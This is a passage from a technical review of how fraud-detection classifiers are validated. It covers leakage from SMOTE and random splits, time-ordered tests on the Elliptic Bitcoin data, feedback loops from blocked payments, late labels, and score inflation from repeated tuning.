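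The inflation that Roy attributes to near-copies may have another cause. Applying SMOTE before the split normally balances the test set too, which raises F1 even without any copying. For example, a classifier that catches 78% of the customers who cancel and wrongly flags 26% of the others would have an F1 of 0.62 at the dataset's real cancellation rate of 26.5%, but 0.76 on a balanced test set. If Roy's flawed procedure balanced the test sets this way, most of the 13.1 points could come from the change in class mix. The comparison with class weighting cannot separate the two causes, because class weighting does not change the test set.

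*Impact of Sampling Techniques and Data Leakage on XGBoost Performance* (Kabane, 2024) takes its near-perfect scores for SMOTE before the split from another team's paper. Only the scores for SMOTE after the split are Kabane's own, so the paper isn't the controlled comparison on the European card dataset that Roy describes.

### Known accounts and information from the future

A random split can put payments from the same card in both the training and validation data. If a thief uses one stolen card ten times and seven of those payments land in training, the model may recognise the other three by the card's history. This isn't necessarily a fault, because some known cards will appear again in production and the bank may well want the model to recognise them. But if the bank wants to know how well the model catches fraud on cards it has never seen, all payments from one card must stay on the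 same side of the split.

Nobody can run this check on the European card dataset, because it has no card or customer numbers. Its features are the time, the amount and 28 anonymised combinations of the original fields.

The Elliptic dataset shows how a shared identity can be hidden in ordinary features. Weber, Weidele and colleagues released it in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (2019) with Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. It contains 203,769 Bitcoin transactions from January 2016 to October 2017, grouped into 49 time steps about two weeks apart. Elliptic labelled 4,545 transactions as illicit, such as those from scams or ransomware, and 42,019 as licit. Weber and colleagues trained on steps 1 to 34 and tested on steps 35 to 49, so the test data came later than the training data.

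Elliptic kept the exact meaning of the features secret. In *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026) worked out what more than 90% of the features mean by comparing their values with the public Bitcoin ledger. Of the 94 features supposed to describe the transaction itself, only 21 do. The others summarise the addresses involved, which work somewhat like account numbers, including how much money the addresses had received and sent, how many transactions they had made and how long they had been active.

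Elliptic calculated these totals as of one point on the ledger, more than a year and a half after the last transaction in the dataset. A detector running in 2017 could not have used the amount an address had received by 2019. Splitting by time does not help, because the features on both sides of the split already contain the later information.

The totals also identify the address, because they are the same for every transaction it takes part in. Elliptic's labels depend on who controls the sending address, so a model can learn the totals of a known criminal's address and classify that address's later transactions correctly without learning anything about criminal behaviour.

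To find features that leak the label, the auditor needs to know when each field's value was recorded, which may not be clear from the field's name. For example, if staff change "card status" to "blocked" after confirming a fraud, that field reveals which transactions were fraudulent.

### What changes when the test comes later

In *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026) measured the effect of time order while keeping the features and learning algorithms the same. Elliptic++ extends the Elliptic data, and its task is to classify addresses, so each case appears only once. Its creators split the file by row position, which doesn't follow time. Liang and colleagues compared this with a split in which every test address first appeared after the training period.

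| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, original split | 91.6% | 78.7% | 0.846 |
| Random forest, time-ordered split | 38.1% | 19.6% | 0.257 |
| Logistic regression, original split | 49.9% | 6.2% | 0.110 |
| Logistic regression, time-ordered split | 19.9% | 52.0% | 0.288 |

Illicit addresses made up 5.4% of the training period and 5.3% of the test period, so rarer crime does not explain the drop. The ranking of the models also changed. On the original split, the random forest scored far better than logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features, and a team using that split would have chosen the forest. It had no advantage on later addresses.

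Liang and colleagues explain that under the original split, training and test addresses come from the same periods and share patterns of activity. Some features may make these patterns easier to learn, because they are block numbers that record when an address first and last appeared on the ledger, and so work as dates. A forest could learn that addresses from a particular fortnight are mostly illicit. That would be a category rule, with the fortnight as the category, and it would be useless for future fortnights.

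They then also removed later information from the features. This changed the features of only 1.45% of training addresses, because most addresses are active for a short time. The forest's F1 rose slightly to 0.291, a change about as large as the usual variation between random seeds. Time order was therefore by far the bigger problem in this dataset. Later information in the features may matter more for the original Elliptic transactions, since almost all of them contain it.

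In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks*, Khaleghpour and McKinney (2026) split the original Elliptic data in time order. They trained a random forest on steps 1 to 34, tuned it on steps 35 to 41 and tested it on steps 42 to 49.

| | Illicit share | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, steps 35 to 41 | 8.6% | 0.977 | 0.925 |
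| Test, steps 42 to 49 | 4.6% | 0.853 | 0.537 |

If illicit cases had only become rarer, average precision would have fallen but AUC would not. AUC did fall, so the illicit transactions, the licit ones or both must have begun to look different. A little of the gap may also come from selection overfitting, because the model was tuned on the validation steps.

Despite the title, this test still had leakage. Khaleghpour and McKinney used only past connections to compute their new features, which describe a transaction's place in the payment network. But they kept Elliptic's original features, which include the later totals, and nearly all of the model's performance came from those. The network features alone had an average precision of 0.049, barely above the 0.046 expected from random scores. Using only past connections also made little difference in this dataset, because no connections run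 between time steps.

### The market closure at step 43

A criminal marketplace on the dark web closed at time step 43, around July 2017. Weber and colleagues plotted F1 for each step and found that every method performed poorly from then on. They also retrained a random forest after every step, assuming the correct labels were immediately available, but it still could not reliably find the new illicit transactions.

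An overall score hides this collapse because more than 60% of the illicit transactions in the test period fall in steps 35 to 41, before the closure. In Maganti's re-evaluation, a random forest reached an overall F1 of 0.821, although it too failed after step 42. A graph neural network, which scores each transaction partly by its neighbours in the payment network, averaged an F1 of 0.381 over steps 35 to 42 and 0.028 over steps 43 to 49.

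The collapse more likely happened because the marketplace's transactions disappeared, leaving other kinds of crime that the model had not learned. Maganti instead attributes it to rarity, arguing that a threshold that suited the training data no longer worked once illicit transactions fell from 11.1% of the labelled total in step 42 to 1.8% in step 43 and 0.3% in step 46. But by step 49 the share was back at 11.8%, as high as in training, and the network's F1 was still only 0.027.

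There are other reasons to read the paper carefully. Its table of labelled transactions per step adds up to 14,650, while the text gives 16,670. It dates the events to early 2019, more than a year after the data end. The networks stopped training when their F1 on the test period stopped improving, so the test period influenced the choice of models. The step-by-step averages above probably describe a weaker version of the network, because they are too low for the best reported version, which had an overall F1 of 0.689.

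In the original paper on this dataset, Weber and colleagues reported that a random forest beat two graph networks, with an F1 score of 0.788 against 0.628 and 0.705. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022), a review, also names the random forest as the best model in that study. Maganti, however, describes a consensus that graph networks beat simpler models on this dataset, and sets out to overturn it. Maganti lists the forest at 0.64 and a graph network at 0.70, and says that the earlier networks saw the test period's connections during training, whereas Weber and colleagues describe training without them.

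Maganti's most surprising result is that leakage lowered a score. Maganti trained the same graph network in two ways, ten times each. Training on the whole payment graph, including the test period but not its labels, gave an F1 of 0.294, while training on only steps 1 to 34 gave 0.689. Maganti attributes the lower score to connections between training and test transactions, but the dataset has no such connections, as Maganti notes elsewhere in the paper. The network rescales its internal values using averages over all the transactions it receives, which may be how the later data interfered. Whatever the cause, an auditor cannot assume that correcting a leak will lower the score.

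### What a time-ordered split still misses

A time-ordered split tests one stretch of history, and the result depends on where that stretch ends. If the Elliptic data had stopped at step 41, Khaleghpour and McKinney's forest would have looked nearly perfect. Testing from several starting dates and reporting each period separately would reveal a collapse like the one after step 41, but only if the data contain such an event. Malware researchers have also found that ignoring time order inflates scores.

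The European card dataset covers only two days, so a time-ordered split only allows training on the first day and testing on the second. That test cannot show how a classifier would perform at Christmas or after fraudsters change their methods.

Labels also arrive late. A cardholder may take weeks to notice and dispute a payment, so the training data for a model trained on 1 March would lack fraud labels for many of February's frauds. A realistic test trains the model only on labels that would have arrived by the training date. Some frauds never get a correct label, partly because the fraud system determines which payments are investigated.

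A score also depends on when the classifier makes its decision. Liang and colleagues describe each test address by everything it did up to the end of the six-month test period, so their F1 of 0.291 applies to a decision made at that point. A system that had to judge an address at its first transaction would have less information.

Benchmarks also leave out the cases that nobody could label, which make up 77% of all transactions in the Elliptic data. A live system would have to score these too, and they may be harder to classify than the labeled ones.

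Reusing the same later period for testing brings back selection overfitting. Google Scholar listed 1,154 citations of the original Elliptic paper in October 2026, and many of the studies built on it use steps 35 to 49 as their test set. Even if each team tests on those steps only once, researchers who read earlier results and try to beat them are still tuning to the same data.

A payment firm has card numbers, years of payments and records of when each dispute arrived, so it can test more strictly than these public datasets allow. The Coinbase study described earlier comes closer to live conditions than the public benchmarks do.

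### Test sets with too much fraud

It is legitimate to balance the training data, but doing the same to the test data changes what the score means. Popova and Gardi used SMOTE on their training data, then tested the same five models on a balanced test set and on the original one, where 123 of 71,202 payments were fraudulent.

| | Precision, balanced | Precision, original | F1, balanced | F1, original |
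|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 99.2% | 16.5% | 0.937 | 0.277 |
| Logistic regression | 97.4% | 6.1% | 0.926 | 0.114 |
| Random forest | 99.8% | 40.2% | 0.924 | 0.544 |
| Neural network | 99.9% | 60.8% | 0.920 | 0.699 |
| Nearest neighbours | 99.7% | 35.6% | 0.916 | 0.494 |

Recall changed by less than five points for every model. Precision fell almost entirely because fraud was rarer, the effect described in the previous section. For the random forest, the calculation in that section predicts a precision of 41%, and the measured precision was 40%.

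Choosing a model by its score on the balanced test also leads to the wrong choice. XGBoost has the highest F1 there but comes fourth on the original data, while the neural network goes from fourth to first. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.6, although five models are too few for the exact value to mean much. On the original test set, logistic regression raised about 1,680 false alarms and the neural network 65. When half the test cases are fraudulent, this difference lowers logistic regression's precision by only 2.5 points.

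The same correction applies to Hayat and Magnier's network. Even if its recall and false positive rate had been genuine, its precision at the dataset's real fraud rate would have been about 18%, not 99.2%.

Popova and Gardi's random forest did better on the original test set without balancing, with an F1 of 0.858. Kabane's XGBoost model also scored slightly higher without SMOTE, at 0.94 against 0.93. A model trained on data that is half fraud predicts fraud far too often, so a team that balances its training data should also reset the alarm threshold, using validation data with the real fraud rate.

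## Checking the labels: when the fraud system creates its own evidence

The checks so far rely on the labels being correct, but in a live fraud system the labels depend partly on which payments the current classifier blocked and which it sent to investigators. When the firm uses those labels to validate the next classifier, a copy of the current one can score higher than a classifier that detects fraud better.

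### Where a payment's label comes from

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes the controls that a card payment passes through. The terminal first checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is active. Simple blocking rules then refuse payments that look clearly fraudulent, such as purchases from an unsecured website. The bank authorises the rest, and soon afterwards further rules and a classifier give each payment a risk score. Investigators phone the cardholders with the riskiest payments and ask whether they made them. Some newer systems skip the investigator and text the cardholder. At many online sellers, the classifier can also block a payment itself.

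| What happens to the payment | Label | When | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system blocks it | None, or "fraud" by assumption | At once | Nobody learns whether it was genuine |
| An investigator checks it | The investigator's finding | Within days | The classifier chose which payments to check |
| The cardholder disputes it | Fraud | Weeks or months later | Until then it looks genuine |
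| Nobody disputes it | Genuine by default | After a set waiting period | Unnoticed fraud counts as genuine |

Researchers call labels selective when a system's own decisions determine which outcomes become known. These decisions can leave most outcomes unknown, as in the eBay study *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its training data from February 2026 included 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked payments whose outcomes will never be known.

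### An invented example: every block counts as fraud

Suppose a system processes 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. It blocks 70 of the frauds and 495 genuine payments, and the firm records every block as fraud. Cardholders later report the 30 frauds that got through. The records now show 595 frauds instead of 100.

According to these records, the system's precision is 565 / 565 = 100%, but its true precision is 70 / 565 = 12.4%. Its recorded recall is 565 / 595 = 95.0%, and its true recall is 70%. The recorded false positive rate is zero, and the true rate is 5%.

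The firm now uses the same records to choose a replacement for the old system. One candidate copies the old system's blocks. Another, a new model, catches 90 of the 100 frauds and flags 99 genuine payments, 50 of which the old system also blocked. The table also includes a perfect classifier for comparison.

| | Recorded precision | Recorded recall | True precision | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
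| Copy of the old system | 100% | 95.0% | 12.4% | 70% |
| New model | 74.1% | 23.5% | 47.6% | 90% |
| Perfect classifier | 100% | 16.8% | 100% | 100% |

Recorded recall ranks the three in the reverse of their true order. The new model appears to miss 455 frauds, but 445 of those were genuine payments that the old system had blocked. The copy scores highest because the validation score mostly measures agreement with the old system.

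The error is part of the shift term. Neither an unused test set nor a time-ordered split would reveal it, because both would contain the same false labels.

This can also keep a category rule in place after the fraud that justified it has stopped. If the old system blocks every gift card payment, the records will show every gift card payment as fraud. A new model trained on those records will learn to block gift cards too, and each block will add another fraud record supporting the rule.

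### How the false alarms build up

In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues simulated this loop at Feedzai, a fraud detection software company. Their data covered eight months and more than 500,000 online applications for accounts at a large bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They only pretended to block applications, so they could still compare each decision with the real label.

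The researchers trained models on three months of data, validated them on the fourth month and tested the best one on the fifth. They ran four rounds, moving every period forward by a month each time, and tried 50 configurations per round. From the second round on, they labeled an application in the training and validation data as fraud if an earlier model had flagged it or if it was a real fraud that the earlier models had missed.

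In every round, the researchers set the alarm threshold so that the false positive rate on the validation data was 5%, a limit that banks commonly require. The actual false positive rate in the test month was higher and kept rising. For older applicants, it rose from 8% in the first round, which had no false labels, to 30% in the last.

Such a rise can happen if the first model flags 5% of genuine applicants and they are recorded as frauds. If the second model flags similar people, they no longer count as false alarms, so it can flag 5% of the remaining genuine applicants and still appear to meet the limit. After n rounds, the true false positive rate is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 5%, 9.8%, 14.3% and 18.5% over the first four rounds. This assumes that each model repeats all its predecessors' false alarms. Real models will repeat only some, but the rate can rise faster in one group than in the whole population,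 as it may have done for the older applicants.

Pombal and colleagues also tried separate thresholds for the two age groups, to keep their false positive rates equal. The rates still tended to diverge in production as false labels accumulated. Dropping older training data seemed to narrow the gap between the apparent and true rates, but widened the gap between the age groups.

Fraudsters also react to the system. In another experiment, Pombal and colleagues added two artificial features that made fraud easy to detect in one group, then made them useless in the test period, as if the fraudsters had adapted. Of 50 models, the ones that would have done best without the change were not the best after it. They had relied on the two features and made too little use of patterns elsewhere in the data.

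### Leaving the blocked payments out

Aparício, Barata and colleagues (2020) faced the same problem with real declined payments in *ARMS*. Their program, also developed at Feedzai, looks for fraud rules that a firm can switch off without losing much. At one online merchant, automatically declined payments outnumbered confirmed frauds by about 14 to 1. The researchers left the declined payments out of training and validation because using them would create a feedback loop, but included them in testing to keep the results comparable to production.

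Only fraud confirmed by analysts or chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) counted as fraud, so the declined payments apparently counted as false alarms. The researchers call the resulting false positive rate "artificially high". For this merchant, they therefore judged the rules by recall, the number of alerts and the number of active rules, and did not try to optimise the rules that decline payments. They could switch off about half of the 193 rules and still keep at least 95% of the original recall. But that recall covers only confirmed fraud, so it leaves out any fraud that the automatic declines prevented.

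The invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the old system blocked 66 of the new model's 90 frauds and missed the other 24.

| How the firm treats blocked payments | Copy: precision | Copy: recall | New model: precision | New model: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them as fraud | 100% | 95.0% | 74.1% | 23.5% |
| Counts them as genuine | 0% | 0% | 12.7% | 80% |
| Leaves them out | No alarms | 0% | 32.9% | 80% |
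| Knows the truth | 12.4% | 70% | 47.6% | 90% |

Leaving out blocked payments leads to the right choice here, but it can lead to a very bad one in other cases. A model that caught the 30 frauds the old system missed and none of the 70 it blocked would have 100% recall on the remaining data. If that model replaced the old system, those 70 frauds would get through.

An auditor can calculate how much the missing labels could matter by assuming that each blocked payment could be either fraudulent or genuine. The new model's precision is then between 12.7% and 74.1%, and its recall between 5% and 96%. These ranges are so wide that the auditor can't tell from the records alone which model is better.

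Whether the omission matters also depends on where the new model will run. The benchmark that Tan and colleagues built from Coinbase payments contains only payments that an earlier filter had allowed, and they limit their conclusions to such payments. It is a fair test for a classifier that will run behind the same filter, but would be a poor one for a classifier that replaces the filter.

### Investigated labels and late labels

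Payments that the bank authorises do eventually get labels, but at different times and for different reasons. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018) built a formal model of this in *Credit Card Fraud Detection: A Realistic Modeling and a Novel Learning Strategy*. Let T_t be the payments authorised on day t, and let r(x) be a payment's rank when the classifier sorts them from most to least risky. Investigators can check only k alerts a day, so the alerts are

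A_t = {x in T_t : r(x) ≤ k}.

Investigators check all recent payments from the alerted cards. Their findings, called *feedbacks* (F_t), arrive almost at once. All other labels arrive after a delay of δ days, when the bank assumes that undisputed payments were genuine. On day t, the bank therefore has findings up to that day, but complete labels only up to day t − δ.

Most studies had assumed that every label arrives promptly. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measure alert precision, the share of the k alerts that are fraudulent, as well as AUC.

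The feedback labels are recent but unrepresentative, because the classifier picked those payments for looking suspicious. The delayed labels cover all authorised payments but may be out of date. The researchers therefore trained one classifier on each set and averaged their fraud probabilities. They compared this with a single classifier trained on both sets together, in which the many delayed labels outweigh the few feedback labels.

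They tested the approach on more than 75 million online payments made by European cardholders between 2013 and 2015. About 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent. The European card dataset from the previous section appears to be the part of this data they published. In the simulation, investigators checked 100 cards a day, and the other labels arrived after seven days. The table gives averages over all days.

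| Training labels | Alert precision, 2013 | Alert precision, 2014–15 | AUC, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedbacks and delayed labels, separate classifiers | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Feedbacks only | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| All labels from the past week (impossible in practice) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Feedbacks and delayed labels, one classifier | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.94 |

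Keeping the labels separate raised alert precision by 21 points in 2013 and 16 points in 2014–15. Precision varied a lot from day to day because the number of frauds varied, but the separate classifiers ranked significantly higher over the whole period.

The choice of metric also affects how the classifiers compare. The one trained only on feedbacks has the lowest AUC of the five, but its alerts are the second most precise. It ranks ordinary payments poorly but suspicious ones well, and investigators see only the suspicious ones.

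The usual correction for an unrepresentative sample made things worse. It gives each training case the weight

w = P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x, y),

where s = 1 means that the case is in the sample. Cases that were likely to be selected count for less. With these weights, the alert precision of the feedback classifier fell from 0.73 to 0.59 in 2013 and to 0.68 in 2014–15, according to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues. They explain that investigators mostly check likely frauds, so the weights play down the very cases that teach the classifier what fraud looks like. The weighted classifier also used a different type of random forest, which may account for some of the loss. When the researchers instead drew the labelled sample at random from payments over €500, weighting did work.

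Weighting is no help at all with blocked payments. Their chance of getting a label is zero, so the formula would divide by zero.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues removed the card number from the features so that a classifier could not raise its score by recognising a stolen card from an earlier fraud. In production, the bank would have blocked the card after detecting the first fraud, so the later frauds on it would not have happened.

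### Letting some suspicious payments through

The most direct way to learn about blocked payments is to approve a few that the system would otherwise block. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda from the travel site Booking.com, describes the common practice of keeping a control group, in which the system always approves a certain percentage of payments, whatever their score. The control group's labels avoid the selection bias that blocking causes, but they still arrive late and may miss some fraud.

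Suppose the system in the invented example lets through a random 10% of the payments it would have blocked, or about 57 payments. About 7 of these turn out to be fraudulent and 50 genuine. Counting each one ten times gives estimates close to the true totals of 70 and 495. The firm can then score any new model on the whole stream by giving the released payments a weight of ten and all other approved payments a weight of one.

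The drawback is that the firm knowingly lets some fraud through. To estimate the precision of its blocks to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, it would have to release about 170 blocked payments, including about 21 frauds. A margin of two points would require releasing about 1,040, including about 130 frauds. Releasing a smaller share of blocked payments would only spread the same losses over a longer time.

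Tax and colleagues suggest choosing the released payments more carefully, for example by favouring those with a low expected cost or an uncertain score. This is cheaper, but the weighting works only if every blocked payment still has some chance of release and the firm records that chance. A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures what a control group costs a payment firm or how much it improves the choice of model.

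In recent work at eBay, Qu and colleagues tried to avoid this cost by estimating the missing outcomes. They trained a system that decides whether to block a payment before or after the card issuer authorises it. A language model wrote the formula used to reward the system for good decisions during training. The reward depended on the real outcome for approved payments and on the risk score from eBay's newest model for blocked ones.

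The researchers tested the system on payments from April to July 2026 and measured precision by value, the share of blocked money that was fraudulent. At 80% recall, precision was 55.2%, compared with 50.4% for a similar system trained only on approved payments and 47.1% for the production model. At 90% recall, the new system's precision was still higher overall, but it was lower than the approved-only system's in three of the four months.

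The test outcomes come from chargebacks, which a blocked payment cannot produce, so the test shows that the estimates were useful for training but not that they were correct for the blocked payments. Qu and colleagues warn against treating the estimates as true labels, because they can carry over the old system's bias. For example, the reward formula sets a lower blocking threshold for riskier groups of customers, based on fraud rates among approved payments only. Validating a model on such estimates would again measure how well it agrees with an existing model.

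### Investigating at random

A firm can also have its investigators check some randomly chosen payments. This doesn't require deliberately letting more fraud through, but each random check replaces a check on a suspicious payment.

Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, tested the effect of random checks on 12 million card payments over 60 days. Investigators could make 100 checks a day, and using five of them for random payments gave significantly worse results than checking the 100 riskiest. This isn't surprising, since with a fraud rate of about 0.2%, the 300 random checks over the 60 days would be expected to find less than one fraud.

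Assuming some labels without checking worked better. Each day, the researchers added 1,000 random unchecked payments to the training data and labelled them all genuine. Only about two of the 1,000 would be fraudulent, and the precision of the top 100 alerts improved by 5.8%. This would be a bad way to build a validation set, though, because any undetected fraud in it would count as genuine.

Insurers usually investigate the most suspicious claims, which can teach them the wrong signs of fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) instead recommends choosing claims at random, with a probability proportional to their predicted risk. A claim with a predicted risk of 40% would be twenty times as likely to be investigated as one with 2%, but either could be chosen. The proposal still lacks a comparison on real data, which would require claims that an insurer had picked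 for investigation purely at random.

Carcillo and colleagues judged random checks by how much they improved the next day's alerts. Such checks can also help validation by revealing frauds that neither the classifier nor the cardholders noticed. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes using fresh audit evidence to decide when a firm may automate its fraud decisions.

### Waiting for the labels to mature

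Late labels are easier to deal with than missing ones, because the firm can wait for them. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports how long fraud labels took to arrive at the payment company Ant International for payments made in April and May 2026.

| Days after the payment | Share of fraud labels received |
|---|---|
| 30 | 65.5% |
| 60 | 85.7% |
| 90 | 93.9% |
| 120 | 98.3% |

It took 135 days for 99% of the labels to arrive. The true delays are probably slightly longer, because the figures include only labels received by late October.

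At this pace, about a third of the frauds in a validation set of month-old payments would be labeled as genuine payments. If a classifier detected quickly and slowly reported frauds equally well, a true precision of 40% would appear to be 26%. If it were better at detecting the quickly reported ones, comparisons with other classifiers would also unfairly favor it.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed a delay of only 7 days, or 15 in a second experiment, so they may have underestimated the problem. The eBay test used the labels available on 1 September 2026, when payments from the end of July were a month old. If eBay's chargebacks arrive as slowly as Ant's fraud labels, the July results are based on incomplete labels.

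Waiting four months gives nearly complete labels, but for payments that are four months old. The European card data suggest that older labels make alerts less precise. A classifier trained on all labels from the past week had alert precision 6 to 8 points higher than one trained on about the same amount of data from the week before. When labels were delayed by 15 days, retraining on them daily was only slightly better than never retraining. In 2014–15, 24% of the checked cards were fraudulent instead of 23%, and in 2013, 24% instead of 20%. At one point the paper's text describes the classifier that was never retrained as the better one, but its results table shows the opposite.

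A firm that cannot wait for all the labels can estimate the final number of frauds from the early reports. If 65.5% of fraud labels normally arrive within 30 days and the firm has 131 by then, it should expect about 200 in total. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the reporting pattern may change and that the early labels may not be typical of the rest. If a new app made reporting easier and 75% of labels arrived within 30 days, the same 200 frauds would produce 150 early labels. The firm would then estimate 229 frauds and see a 15% rise that had not happened.

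Lenders face a similar problem because loan defaults also take time to appear. *Drift or Immaturity?* (2026) finds that correcting for the age of the labels is important when looking for real changes in default rates, but that estimating how fast defaults appear in each new group of loans rarely helps.

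## Working out how much repeated tuning has inflated a score

Even with correct labels and a clean split, the winning model's score can be too high because the team chose the model for its score. The amount of inflation depends on how many versions the team tried, how many labelled cases it compared them on, and how similar the versions were.

### The best of many equal models

Suppose a team compares 100 models on 1,000 validation examples, and every model has a true accuracy of 90%. The standard error of each measured accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. If the models make their mistakes independently, the highest of the 100 scores will on average be 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy, at about 92.4%.

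| Versions tried | Standard errors above the truth | Best score, 1,000 examples | Best score, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 92.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 93.1% | 91.0% |

The inflation depends more on the amount of data than on the number of versions tried. Going from 100 versions to 1,000 adds only 0.7 points, so an auditor who has to guess how many versions a team tried can guess high without changing the estimate much. Cutting the number of examples to a tenth makes the inflation about three times as large.

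Repeated tuning can inflate recall even on a large validation set. If a set of 10,000 payments contains 100 frauds and every model truly catches 80% of them, the standard error of each model's recall is 4 points, and the best of 100 models will have a measured recall of about 89%. Prompt optimisers often use even smaller samples. The DSPy optimiser mentioned earlier compared prompts on batches of 35 examples. If 20 prompts all had a true accuracy of 80%, the best score on such a batch would be about 12 points too high.

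In these examples, picking the top scorer does no harm beyond making the reported number wrong, because all the candidates are equally good. Now suppose one of the 100 models has a true accuracy of 91% and the rest have 90%. On 1,000 examples, the better model would get the top score only about one time in twelve, compared with one in a hundred if the team picked at random. The team would usually release a 90% model, believing it was more accurate than that.

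### A limit on the error, and when it fails

The 2.4 points are an average. The union bound gives a limit that the error will probably not exceed. For one model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality states that the probability of the measured accuracy being off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of examples. With k models, the probability that at least one of them is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

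ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 6.4 points for 100 models and 4.3 points for one. The formula is conservative because it covers errors in both directions and allows for an accuracy of 50%, where chance errors are largest. If the team knows that the true accuracy is near 90%, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 3.3 points for 100 models.

The union bound holds whether or not the models are similar, but similar models inflate the score less. If two independent models each have 90% accuracy, one will be right and the other wrong on 18% of the examples. For two versions of one network with slightly different learning rates, that figure might be only 4%. The best of 100 versions that similar would score 91.1% on average, compared with 92.4% for the best of 100 independent models. Luck that all the versions share, such as an unusually easy validation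 set, moves their scores together, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest.

The bound does require the team to fix all 100 models before it sees any validation scores. Tuning is usually adaptive, with each version depending on how the previous ones scored, and this can inflate the score far more. For example, a test might have 1,000 yes/no questions whose answers are coin flips, so no model's true accuracy can exceed 50%. A participant submits 100 sets of random answers and then reverses every set that scored below 50%. The sets now score about 51.3% on average. A majority vote over them scores about 60%, which is 10 points too high. The best single set would have scored about 54%, and the bound for 101 fixed models is still only 6.4 points.

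Few teams would do this on purpose, but testing many small changes one at a time and then combining all the ones that raised the score is similar.

A bound that covers adaptive tuning has to include every model the team might have reached. If the team learns from each of 100 scores only whether the latest change helped, there are about 2^100 possible paths and the bound rises to 19 points. That is too wide to help judge a real score, so the measured effects of tuning are a better guide.

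### Overtuning in published experiments

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) separates two effects of tuning that are easy to confuse. The paper studies the search for good hyperparameters, the settings a team chooses before training, such as the depth of a decision tree. An invented example shows the difference between the two effects.

| | Validation error | True error |
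|---|---|---|
| Starting configuration | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Best after 20 trials | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| Best after 200 trials | 9.0% | 11.6% |

*Meta-overfitting* is the true error of the current choice minus its validation error, here 11.6 − 9.0 = 2.6 points. It is the selection term from the first section. *Overtuning* is the true error of the current choice minus the lowest true error among all choices so far, here 11.6 − 11.0 = 0.6 points. Stopping after 20 trials would have given the team a better model.

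If validation inflates every configuration's score by the same amount, there is meta-overfitting but no overtuning, and the team still picks the right model. Overtuning can occur only if the validation scores rank two configurations in the wrong order.

To compare different tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest improvement the search had achieved. In the example, that is 0.6 / (12.5 − 11.0) = 0.4, so the later trials lost 40% of that improvement. A value above 1 means the final choice is worse than the starting configuration.

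The researchers calculated this for seven published collections of tuning runs, using separate test data to estimate the true error. About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their best gain. About 10% ended with a worse configuration than they started with. One collection had almost no overtuning, but in two others it affected more than half the runs, and more than 15% ended up worse than they started.

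These percentages leave out the 38.5% of all runs in which no choice improved on the starting configuration by more than 0.001 on the test data. Excluding them was reasonable because the ratio is unstable when the possible gain is close to zero. But in these runs, tuning could improve the score least and could most easily leave it below its starting point. The bad outcomes make up at least 6% of all runs, and the published figures do not show how much higher the true share is.

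### What raises the risk

One of the seven collections varied the conditions systematically. It contains 14,400 runs of 500 trials each, on ten two-class classification tasks. Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these runs to estimate how each condition affected the odds of overtuning. The model's coefficients convert to the following odds ratios.

| Change in conditions | Odds of overtuning multiplied by |
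|---|---|
| CatBoost instead of a penalised linear model | 5.0 |
| XGBoost instead of a penalised linear model | 3.8 |
| Neural network instead of a penalised linear model | 3.3 |
| Tuning for AUC instead of accuracy | 2.1 |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of one validation set | 0.75 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 0.62 |
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | 0.53 |

Flexible learning algorithms carry the most risk of overtuning, and CatBoost and XGBoost are among the most common choices for fraud data. Tuning for AUC led to overtuning more often than tuning for accuracy, but when overtuning happened, the relative loss was about 20% smaller with AUC. The odds of overtuning also rose as the search went on, levelling off at roughly twice their initial value after about three quarters of the 500 trials.

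A second model describes meta-overfitting. For CatBoost tuned for AUC on a single validation set, with 500 examples in all, it implies that the winning score is about 7 points too high. With 5,000 examples and repeated cross-validation, the figure falls to about 2 points. Both figures are rough because the model assumes that the effects of these conditions add up.

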